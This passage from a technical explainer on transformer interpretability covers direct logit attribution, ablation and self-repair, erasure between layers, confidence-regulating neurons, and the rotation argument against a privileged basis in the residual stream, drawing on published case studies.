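Researchers found that head 10.7 mostly suppresses copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so the same mechanism lowers the logit of "Mary" even though it is the correct answer.

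Part of the evidence comes from the weights-only method, which McDougall and colleagues applied with the first MLP layer included. They calculated what the head would add to every logit if it attended to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to most if the stream at the current position predicted a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it was the predicted token itself.

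To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers kept the head's output only from the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that moment. From each of those tokens, they kept only the part of the output that lowered the token's own logit. The model's predictions then moved 76.9% less from the originals than when they removed the head's direct effect altogether. They measured this on ordinary text, so it is much broader evidence than the name task could provide. The figure concerns only the head's direct effect, but a separate ablation of different paths showed that most of the head's influence on the loss was direct.

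The reason such heads form is less clear. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed the model from overconfident to underconfident, which fits the hedging idea. But McDougall and colleagues note that better-calibrated confidence could be a by-product of suppressing naive copying. They found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models, but did not work out the mechanism in those models in as much detail.

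### Factual recall

Chughtai and colleagues studied how language models recall facts, including how they arrive at both the right kind of answer and the correct one. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of", and tested them mainly on Pythia-2.8b. They used only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens.

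Splitting the attribution by source position revealed three types of attention head. Subject heads extract facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still strongly promotes "basketball". Relation heads promote many countries or many sports, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads.

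In one mixed head, given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the relation tokens contribute slightly more to "games" (1.08) than to "basketball" (1.03). The subject tokens contribute 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which brings the totals to 1.43 for "basketball" and 1.35 for "games".

Chughtai and colleagues argue that the whole model combines several components that each raise the correct answer's logit but favour different sets of other tokens. The correct answer stands out only when their contributions are added. Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct token's logit (measured against the vocabulary average), relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages exclude several components that lowered this logit, so they aren't shares of the net logit.

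To check that all four groups matter, the researchers removed each group's direct path to the logits. The table gives the resulting increase in loss for three of the relations.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

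The loss rose every time, but increases of 11% and 17% only weakly support the claim that every group is important for every relation. The test is also close to the attribution itself, since it deletes the terms that the attribution measures. It confirms that these terms affect the final probabilities but doesn't show what information the heads depend on.

To test whether the relation heads in Pythia-2.8b use the subject, the researchers took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and put them into a prompt about another, keeping the relation the same. Performance did not fall on average on the sports prompts, and the logit difference fell slightly on the country prompts. The relation heads therefore seem to make little use of the subject.

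Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, but the division of roles between heads was different in Pythia-6.9b. One of its relation heads promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it was reading from the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same list of sports for every player. Earlier layers had evidently copied information about the player into the relation's positions. Direct logit attribution alone would have attributed this information to the relation instead of the subject.

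Later work has taken up both the method and the additive account. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reimplemented the sorting of heads, because the original code was not public, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the additive account as part of the current picture of recall. Studies of newer models suggest that the details vary, however:

- *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) asked models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, questions with several right answers, such as the cities in a country. Its comparison of runs with and without attention to the subject indicates that later MLP layers use information about the subject to promote answers. In Pythia-2.8b, the MLP layers had seemed largely indifferent to the subject.
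- *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) used interventions and found that early attention layers play a larger part in recall in Qwen-based models than in GPT-style ones.
- *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that contradicted a known fact. The last layer alone accounted for about half of the logits of the true and false answers. Ablating the heads that looked most important also worked less well than expected. The study leaves open whether the method missed the specialized heads or whether the work is spread over more of them.

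The idea that several contributions add up to the answer has therefore held in a few model families of up to about 7 billion parameters, but the particular mix of contributions in Pythia-2.8b looks much less general.

### A transformer trained on Sudoku

It is often easier to say what a head should do in Sudoku than in language, because Sudoku has exact rules: every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each of its 729 main tokens stands for placing one digit in one cell. The model correctly completed 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

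Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the board, such as a single box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow calculated how much these heads directly contribute to the logits of the placement tokens at the point where the starting clues end, averaged over 6,400 puzzles. When a column already contained a 5, for example, a head specialized on that part of the board lowered the logits for placing another 5 anywhere in the column, and it raised them when the 5 was missing. This suggests that these heads help enforce the rules.

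The attribution could still be misleading if later layers cancelled the heads' outputs or produced the same effect without them. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of each of three heads with its average over 1,280 puzzles and recomputed the rest of the model. They measured the change in the logits of illegal placements, both in the head's own region and in a control region of the same kind.

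| Head | Its region | Change in its region | Change in control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 6 | columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Layer 5, head 8 | rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Layer 6, head 3 | box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Ablating a head made illegal placements more plausible only where that head had been suppressing them. For the first head, the logits of illegal moves rose by 1.6 more in its own columns than in the control region, which made those moves about five times as likely relative to illegal moves in the control region. The attribution showed which digits the heads suppress, and the ablation showed that the model depends on that suppression. But the test covers only three heads, and a rise of 1.7 might not change any move if the illegal placement's logit started far below those of the legal ones.

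The last MLP layer instead helps the model decide which cell to fill next. When only one digit can go in a cell, the correct digit already has a higher logit than the other eight before this layer in 98.8% of cases. A few neurons dedicated to that cell then raise the logits of all nine digits by nearly the same amount. Attributing the logit difference between two digits in the cell would therefore give these neurons scores close to zero, but removing a cell's neurons lowered the probability of the correct placement by 0.59.

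### Elliptic curves

Attention heads do much of the visible computation in the Sudoku model, but the results are very different for a small model trained on a problem in number theory. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank describes how many solutions it has in fractions. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many. A curve of rank 1 has infinitely many, all of which come from combining a single basic solution with a finite set of others. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 two-layer transformers to tell the two ranks apart from 128 numbers per curve. The number at each prime position p comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo p. The models were right about 99% of the time.

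Each model's answer is read from the stream at one extra position, which starts with the same learned vector for every curve. Konda decomposed the difference between the two class logits at this position into contributions from the heads and MLP layers. On average, the absolute contribution of the second MLP layer was 3.2 times that of the first and 7.5 times that of an individual head.

There are eight heads, though, so their absolute contributions would together be about as large as the second MLP layer's. But all the heads together accounted for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. This result is more informative, because a component that contributes the same amount for every curve can have a large attribution without helping to tell the ranks apart. The MLP's contributions vary a great deal. Konda found 20 neurons in the second MLP layer that together contributed an average of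 9.71 towards rank 0 on rank-0 curves, but only 1.19 on rank-1 curves. The circuit indicates rank 1 mainly by contributing little towards rank 0.

Attention is important even though the heads' direct contribution is small, because information about a curve can only reach the output position through attention. Direct logit attribution credits the MLP because the MLP converts that information into a decision.

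Konda used activation patching to find out which inputs matter, replacing the stream at one position in a rank-1 run with the stream from a rank-0 run. Position 31 had the largest effect, although one of the first-layer heads Konda examined gave it less than 1% of its attention. The same head gave 10% to position 11, which had little effect. These experiments altered positions and did not remove whole components, so the claim that the second MLP layer dominates rests on attribution. Konda's only reported ablation, of a single neuron, shifted the average logit difference by just 0.026.

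## When a component's direct effect differs from its total effect

Direct logit attribution leaves out what later layers do with a component's output. A head's output in layer 2 can change where a head in layer 5 attends, or activate a neuron in layer 9. To measure this influence, researchers change a component's output and observe the effect on the rest of the model.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

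McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow three definitions from the study of causal inference. Each compares a token's logit in an ordinary run with its logit after an intervention:

- For the total effect, we replace the component's output and let every later component recompute its own.
- For the direct effect, we replace the component's output and hold all other components at their original outputs.
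- For the indirect effect, we keep the component's original output and give the later components the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

In the toy model that chose between "Mary" and "John", head A contributed 1.6 to the logit difference of 1.8, and the MLP's three neurons contributed 1.2, −0.6 and 0.2. Suppose that the last two neurons output zero without head A. Removing head A then changes the MLP's output from (2, 1) to (2, 2) and the final stream from (7, 1) to (3, 0).

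| What changes when we remove head A | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Head A's own output disappears | −1.60 |
| The MLP writes (2, 2) instead of (2, 1) | +0.40 |
| The normalization scale falls from 5 to 2.12 | +0.81 |
| Total | −0.39 |

With the scale fixed, the direct effect of −1.6 and the indirect effect of +0.4 add up to a total effect of −1.2. They add exactly because the logit is a sum of the components' terms, so any change in it must come from changes in those terms. The smaller scale then offsets most of that −1.2.

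Baroni and colleagues include the change in scale in the direct effect, whereas McGrath and colleagues hold the scale fixed. With the scale fixed, the direct effect of deleting a component equals the negative of its DLA.

### Choosing a replacement

An intervention replaces a component's original output with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, which, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, keeps the overall statistics of the activations but removes whatever depended on the particular input. Resample ablation uses the component's output on some other input. These outputs can vary a lot from one input to another, so McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 15 alternative prompts. Activation patching is the general name for copying an activation from one run into another, often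 from a prompt that differs from the original in one respect.

Ablation measures a head's effect relative to whatever replaces its output. If head A's average output is (3, 1), mean ablation at a fixed scale has a direct effect of (1, 2) · (−1, −1)/5 = −0.6, compared with −1.6 for zero ablation. The difference of 1.0 comes from the head's average output, which is the same for every prompt. DLA measures relative to the zero vector, so a head that writes the same vector on every input can have a large attribution even though mean ablation would change nothing.

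These methods change what every later component receives. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on the name task, restricts the change to chosen paths through the model, such as the path from a head to a later head's queries.

Researchers can also estimate effects from gradients, which measure how much one value in the model would change if another changed slightly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that an ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect effects. Looking only at the next layer doesn't solve this, because the residual stream lets a direct effect skip many layers. The paper proposes controlling which routes the gradient can follow, then multiplying the gradient by the earlier activation. The result only approximates the effect of an ablation, because a gradient describes small changes and an ablation is a large one.

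### A head that works through another head

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, some sentences later, "Ada" appears again. Many transformers then predict "Lovelace" with the help of an induction head, an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains why such a head can't work alone. It has to attend to "Lovelace" because the token before it was "Ada", but a head computes each attention weight from the residual streams at only two positions, and the embedding of "Lovelace" holds no information about the preceding token.

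An earlier head supplies this information. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how this works in attention-only models with two layers. Applied to the example, the steps are:

1. At the position of "Lovelace", a first-layer head attends to the previous position, which it identifies by matching position vectors. It adds information about the token there, "Ada", to the stream.
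2. At the second "Ada", the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token.
3. The induction head's key at "Lovelace" comes from what the first-layer head wrote there. The query and the key match, so the induction head attends to "Lovelace".
4. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position and raises its logit.

DLA attributes the prediction to the induction head. The first-layer head, called a previous-token head, writes its useful output at an earlier position. The unembedding doesn't use that position for this prediction, so the output's direct effect is exactly zero. Splitting the induction head's attribution by source position doesn't reveal the previous-token head either, because the split treats the attention pattern as fixed and the previous-token head acts by changing that pattern. Even a gradient can miss this effect, because an attention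 weight already close to 1 barely responds to a small change in the key.

Ablation can show the dependence. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ablated eight or nine previous-token heads in each of three models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model ranked the right token first on an artificial induction task.

| Model | Before ablation | Without previous-token heads | Without matched random heads |
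|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

In the first two models, only the previous-token heads mattered. In OLMoE, intervening on random heads caused most of the same damage, so the evidence for a specific dependence on previous-token heads is weaker. All three models also did badly on the task before any intervention, which leaves little room to measure a drop.

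Unlike attributions, total effects don't add up across components. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports that ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning, the improvement a model gets from earlier text. This is probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for induction to get right. The effect of removing one head therefore depends on which other heads remain.

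### An output that later heads erase

A component can also have a large attribution that later layers cancel. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer GPT-2-style model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The model was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

Elhage and colleagues guessed that some components might free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote, because a transformer has many more neurons and head outputs than its stream has coordinates. Janiak and colleagues tested this guess and call the deletion erasure. A component writes a vector, other components use it, and a later component reads the vector and writes its negative.

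To measure erasure they defined the projection ratio,

PR(a, b) = a · b / ‖b‖²,

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. It gives the proportion of b that is present in a. If an early head writes b = (4, 2) and a later one writes a = (−3, −2), the ratio is (−12 − 4)/20 = −0.8, so the later head removes 80% of the earlier head's output.

The researchers followed each component's output through the model on 300 random samples of its training data. The output of head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2) had a projection ratio with the stream of about 1 from the moment it was written until the end of layer 1, then dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of it, and in a quarter of cases they removed more than 112.8%, which made the projection negative.

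To test whether the six heads wrote in the opposite direction because of L0H2's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the stream these heads used to compute their value vectors, leaving it in place everywhere else. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention stayed at 0.91. Most of the erasure therefore depends on the six heads reading what L0H2 wrote. The ratio still fell in later layers, which suggests that other components also take part.

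The erasure also affects the logits. At every position in 30 further samples, the researchers attributed the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. They compared L0H2's attribution with that of the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of what L0H2 seemed to contribute. This is less than the 90.7% for the vector as a whole, but the slope covers only particular logit differences and leaves out anything the six heads would have written without L0H2.

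Janiak and colleagues then built four prompts on which DLA would give misleading results. They looked for tokens whose unembedding rows point in a similar direction to L0H2's output, and for each token wrote a prompt that would lead the model to predict it.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
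| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class whose next line starts with "def" | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2's attribution substantially favoured the top prediction each time. The researchers then gave the head inputs from 300 unrelated texts and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Its attribution hardly changed, so it would have favoured "bottom" over "top" whatever the sentence was about. When they did the same to the four heads with the highest attributions on these prompts, the attributions changed greatly.

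This experiment shows that L0H2 isn't using the prompt to choose "bottom". It can't show on its own that the head's contribution doesn't last, because a head that adds a constant preference for some tokens would behave the same way. The erasure measurements provide that evidence. Janiak and colleagues chose the prompts to make the problem as visible as possible, so the four cases don't indicate how often it arises in practice.

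### Whether cancellation is an error

The final stream contains L0H2's output and the six heads' outputs that oppose it. DLA includes a term for each of the seven outputs, and their sum is the correct net contribution. Janiak and colleagues rely on this when they use DLA to measure how closely the positive and negative terms match. But they overstate DLA's assumption when they argue that a vector, once written, must stay in the stream.

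It is a mistake to read a single term as the head's influence on the prediction. If L0H2 scores +1 and the heads that erase its output score −0.9 in total, then L0H2 directly adds 1 to the logit, but L0H2 and the erasing heads together add 0.1. Only the 0.1 measures L0H2's total effect on the prediction. Large opposing terms are also normal, as Oskin's count of contributions for and against the predicted token showed.

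DLA doesn't show which terms are linked. A list of scores for 32 heads doesn't indicate, for example, that six of the negative scores exist because of L0H2. Adding up the whole list gives the right logit, but we have to intervene to find the linked terms. Cancellation can therefore lead a reader to misinterpret the scores, and the attributions alone give no way to avoid this.

### Corrections between layers in larger models

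One head in a four-layer model is weak evidence about models in everyday use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in seven families of open-weight models. They calculated the cosine similarity between the total outputs of each pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

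In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, with some pairs as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. This opposition between neighbouring layers was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, possibly because their architectures apply dropout after the attention and MLP layers, randomly switching off parts of the network during training. In OLMo 7B, the opposition was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it.

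Two independent random vectors with 4,096 coordinates would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. But the layers aren't independent, and their outputs could have a negative similarity if both layers respond to something earlier in the stream. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up and down before the next layer read it. The amount the next layer wrote in the opposite direction changed almost in proportion, which suggests that it was responding directly to that output. When they removed the output altogether, some layers switched from writing against its direction to writing along it.

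Patrawala and colleagues also calculated how a layer would respond to a small change along different directions of the stream. For pairs of layers with the correction, they examined the fifty directions that carried the most of the earlier layer's output. The next layer tended to reverse some of these directions completely and strengthen others by about half. In pairs without the correction, it mostly left them unchanged. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the context. They did not test this idea directly, but their results are compatible with it.

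These figures measure overlap in the residual stream, not effects on logits. If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of −0.2 is also a projection ratio of −0.2, so the second layer removes a net fifth of the first layer's output, much less than is erased of L0H2's output. Some of this removal may also be in directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding. Still, a middle layer's attribution in Llama 3.1 8B may well include some output that the next layer removes. Much of the detailed work on DLA used GPT-2, which doesn't have this pattern.

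### Self-repair

Ablation can also be misleading, because later components may compensate for the loss by changing their outputs, as other heads did when Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers. Researchers call this self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues compared layers' direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. On most prompts and in most layers, ablating a layer did less damage than its direct attribution suggested. They had expected at least as much damage, since ablation deletes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

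To find out why, they recorded every layer's attribution before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 raised the attribution of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Some late MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit in the ordinary run lowered it less after an attention layer supporting that token was ablated.

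Erasure and compensation by a later component can produce the same total effect. Suppose an output is y = x + f(x), where x is normally 1 and ablation sets it to 0. If f(x) = −x, the later component f always erases x, and y is 0 with or without the ablation. If instead f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, f replaces x only when x is missing, and y is again the same in both cases, this time 1. Ablating x changes nothing in either model, although x normally supplies the whole output in the second and has no lasting influence in the first.

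When a middle layer of Chinchilla was ablated, later attention layers raised the logit more and later MLP layers suppressed it less, which together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This compensation most closely matched the ablated layer's direct effect at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the two explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation for that layer came from the MLP layers. The model was trained without dropout, so self-repair can't simply be a consequence of dropout, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had guessed.

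Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended earlier work to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. On a million tokens, many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, as did heads in the later layers of other models.

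Repair varied widely around these averages. Ablating the same head triggered almost no repair on some tokens, while on others the response was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the attribution on a given token barely predicted the effect of ablation there.

Part of the repair comes from the change in the normalization scale. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and removing it shrinks the scale by a factor of 1.02, the logit falls to 14.79 instead of 14.5, so the change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this change makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they present the figure as a rough indication. The change in scale explains why even heads in the last layer seem to undergo repair.

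How much the scale changes depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that, on the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the scale fell on 91% of them under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, which had no later components to respond to it, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to that logit. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the scale fixed, using path patching or avoiding zero ablation to keep the model closer to its normal behaviour.

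A few neurons account for much of the remaining repair. These neurons had often been cancelling part of the head's output and now cancel less. In Llama-7B, the single most helpful of 11,008 neurons in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for a given head on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

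It is still unclear why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favour models that still work without them. Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, that each layer reduces whatever error remains in the answer built up so far in the stream. If one head doesn't reduce an error, the error is still there for a later head to reduce. However, they observed informally that models don't seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads, which counts against this as a general explanation. They also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into states it never reaches on real text.

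### Neurons that change confidence through the scale

A component can influence the prediction even if no later layer reads its output and its attribution is almost zero. Suppose the toy model's stream had a third coordinate with zero weight in the unembedding. The final stream (7, 1, 0) has a root mean square of 4.08, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 9/4.08 = 2.20, and the odds are about 9 to 1. If a neuron adds (0, 0, 10), the root mean square rises to 7.07, the difference falls to 1.27 and the odds drop to 3.6 to 1. The neuron's DLA is zero for every token and the ranking of the tokens doesn't change, but the prediction becomes less confident.

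In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues showed that real models contain such neurons, which they call entropy neurons. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 small for neurons whose write vectors were large but had nearly the same effect on every token's logit. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a large write vector suggests that the neuron does something useful.

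They then looked at the unembedding matrix to see where the entropy neurons write. A singular value decomposition finds 768 perpendicular directions in the stream and the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along each one. The factor drops to nearly zero at around the 755th direction, so a vector along any of the last dozen or so directions adds length to the stream but barely affects any logit. The neurons write almost entirely along these last directions.

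To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, first letting the scale change and then holding it fixed. They used 25,600 tokens and compared six entropy neurons with 100 random ones. Fixing the scale removed most of the effect for some entropy neurons but made no significant difference for the random ones. They also found similar neurons in LLaMA2 7B and in the Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models they tested.

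One of these neurons is especially active when a text repeats itself. The researchers built sequences in which the same 100 tokens appear twice, so that induction heads can predict the second half with great confidence. During the second half, they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first half. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and limits it when the prediction is wrong.

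When the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell considerably. The head's indirect effect therefore partly works against its direct one. It directly raises the logit of the repeated token, but it also helps activate the neuron, which reduces the model's confidence in that token.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which regulate confidence by shifting each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency. These neurons write in directions that the unembedding does read, so DLA detects them whenever the tokens being compared differ in frequency.

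### What an attribution allows one to say

A high attribution means that, in this run and at this scale, the component's output raises the token's score by the stated amount through the unembedding. Showing that the component responds to something in the prompt requires comparing its attribution across prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend including prompts with different correct answers, since a head such as L0H2 will favour the same tokens on all of them. An ablation is needed to show that the prediction depends on the component.

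Even if ablating a component changes the output little, the component may still have supplied the answer in the original run. Comparing the attributions of later components before and after the ablation helps explain why the change was small. Components that start to support the answer token have replaced the missing contribution. Components that opposed the token and now oppose it less had been cancelling the ablated component's output. If no attribution changes with the normalization scale held fixed, the compensation came from the normalization.

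Choosing components by attribution alone can select too many. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared ways of finding circuits in transformers trained on symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits data points. Circuits built from the highest attributions were consistently larger than those found by patching, which suggests that the attribution-based circuits included components the task didn't need. The exact sizes are less informative because they depend on a cut-off the researchers had to pick, and no choice was clearly right.

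A low attribution means only that the component's output adds little to the chosen logit or logit difference. Previous-token heads and entropy neurons have low attributions but can change the prediction considerably. Before leaving a component out of an explanation, a researcher has to ablate it at every position with the scale free to change. Even a small total effect isn't conclusive, since another component may have compensated for the ablated one.

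## Privileged basis: definition and the rotation argument

Direct logit attribution divides the final residual stream by component. We could instead divide it by coordinate, but the result would explain something only if individual coordinates have their own roles in the model. We can rotate the stream and the weights together without changing the model's output, which suggests that individual coordinates have no such roles.

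### The definition

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a vector has a privileged basis when some aspect of the model's architecture encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. Their example was an activation function such as ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately. They sorted the vectors in a transformer as follows:

| Vector | What one coordinate stands for | Privileged basis |
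|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | one entry in the vocabulary | yes |
| Attention pattern | the weight on one position | yes |
| MLP activations | one neuron | yes |
| Logits | the score of one token | yes |
| Residual stream | nothing in particular | no |
| Queries, keys and values | nothing in particular | no |
| Outputs of heads and MLP layers | nothing in particular | no |

An MLP layer's activations have a privileged basis, but the vector the layer adds to the residual stream does not. Elhage and colleagues concluded that it doesn't make sense to study the stream's coordinates as if they were neurons. Methods that don't depend on the choice of axes still work on the stream, as they do for word embeddings.

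This definition mentions only the architecture, but training can single out axes too. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives two ways to create a privileged basis in a small network: adding an activation function to the hidden layer, or penalizing the sum of the absolute values of that layer's coordinates during training. For the vector (3, 4), that sum is 7. Rotating the axes so that the vector becomes (5, 0) lowers the sum to 5, so the penalty favours vectors that lie along an axis. The sum of squares is 25 either way, so penalizing it would favour no axes. A broader definition therefore covers anything in the architecture or training that singles out particular axes.

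### The rotation argument

The case against a privileged basis in the residual stream has three premises:

- **P1:** Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix.
- **P2:** Normalization commutes with rotation once we fold its gain into the next matrix. In other words, rotating and then normalizing gives the same result as normalizing and then rotating.
- **P3:** Training prefers no particular set of axes.

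P1 and P2 imply that we can rotate the stream of any model without changing the function it computes. Together with P3, they imply that the coordinates of a trained model have no special status.

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove the first part for transformers with RMSNorm. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. We multiply every matrix W that writes to the stream by R, giving RW, and every matrix W that reads from it by Rᵀ, giving WRᵀ. We can then follow the rotated model through one pass:

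1. The embedding writes Rx where it used to write x.
2. A rotation preserves length, so the normalization scale is the same as before. If the normalized stream was x̂, it is now Rx̂.
3. A layer reads (W_in Rᵀ)(R x̂) = W_in x̂. The two rotations cancel, so the neurons and attention heads receive exactly the numbers they received before.
4. The layer's internal result a is therefore unchanged, and the layer writes (R W_out) a, which is its old output rotated by R.
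5. The model adds this to the stream: Rx + R F(x) = R(x + F(x)).
6. After the last layer, the unembedding reads (W_U Rᵀ)(R x̂) = W_U x̂, so every logit is the same.

The rotation also changes the biases that a layer adds to the stream, but not the biases inside the layer. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the rotation doesn't need to commute with the layer's nonlinear function, because it cancels before the function acts.

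The neuron from the first section, with read vector (0.6, 0.8) and write vector (−1, 2), shows the cancellation in numbers. On a stream of (3, 4) its activation was 5 and it added (−5, 10). Take the rotation

R = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]],

which turns (p, q) into (0.6p − 0.8q, 0.8p + 0.6q). The stream becomes (−1.4, 4.8) and the read vector becomes (−0.28, 0.96). Their dot product is 0.392 + 4.608, which is still 5. The write vector becomes (−2.2, 0.4), so the neuron now adds (−11, 2), which is (−5, 10) rotated.

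Step 5 works only if both terms are rotated by the same matrix R. *ARO* (2026) notes that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must therefore share one R. A different rotation at each layer would require an added matrix to convert the stream from one set of axes to the next.

Researchers have also checked the result numerically, because rounding error could in principle break it. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms the cancellation to about 14 decimal places, and that rotating the stream without adjusting the matrices that read it changes the model's function. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, rotated a trained language model with 200 million parameters and a test loss of about 3.02. Random rotations tended to increase the loss very slightly, but by much less than it varies between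 training runs with different random initial weights.

Engineers use this freedom to make models run with less memory and compute. Ashkboos and colleagues choose rotations that order the stream's coordinates from most to least variance, then delete the last coordinates and the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLaMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. Only the deletion, not the rotations, changes the model's predictions. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they can run with 4-bit numbers.

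None of this establishes P3. Suppose the 300th coordinate of a model's residual stream represented whether the text is in French. A rotated copy of that model would spread the same information over many coordinates and make identical predictions, and the algebra doesn't determine which of the two training will produce. P3 would hold if the random initial weights favoured no axes and rotating a model before a training step gave the same result as rotating it afterwards. Plain gradient descent meets the second condition, but Adam, the optimizer behind most language models, doesn't, because it adjusts the step size separately for each stored weight. Elhage and colleagues found in 2023 that trained residual streams favour some coordinates, and they provisionally attribute this to Adam.

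### Why only rotations

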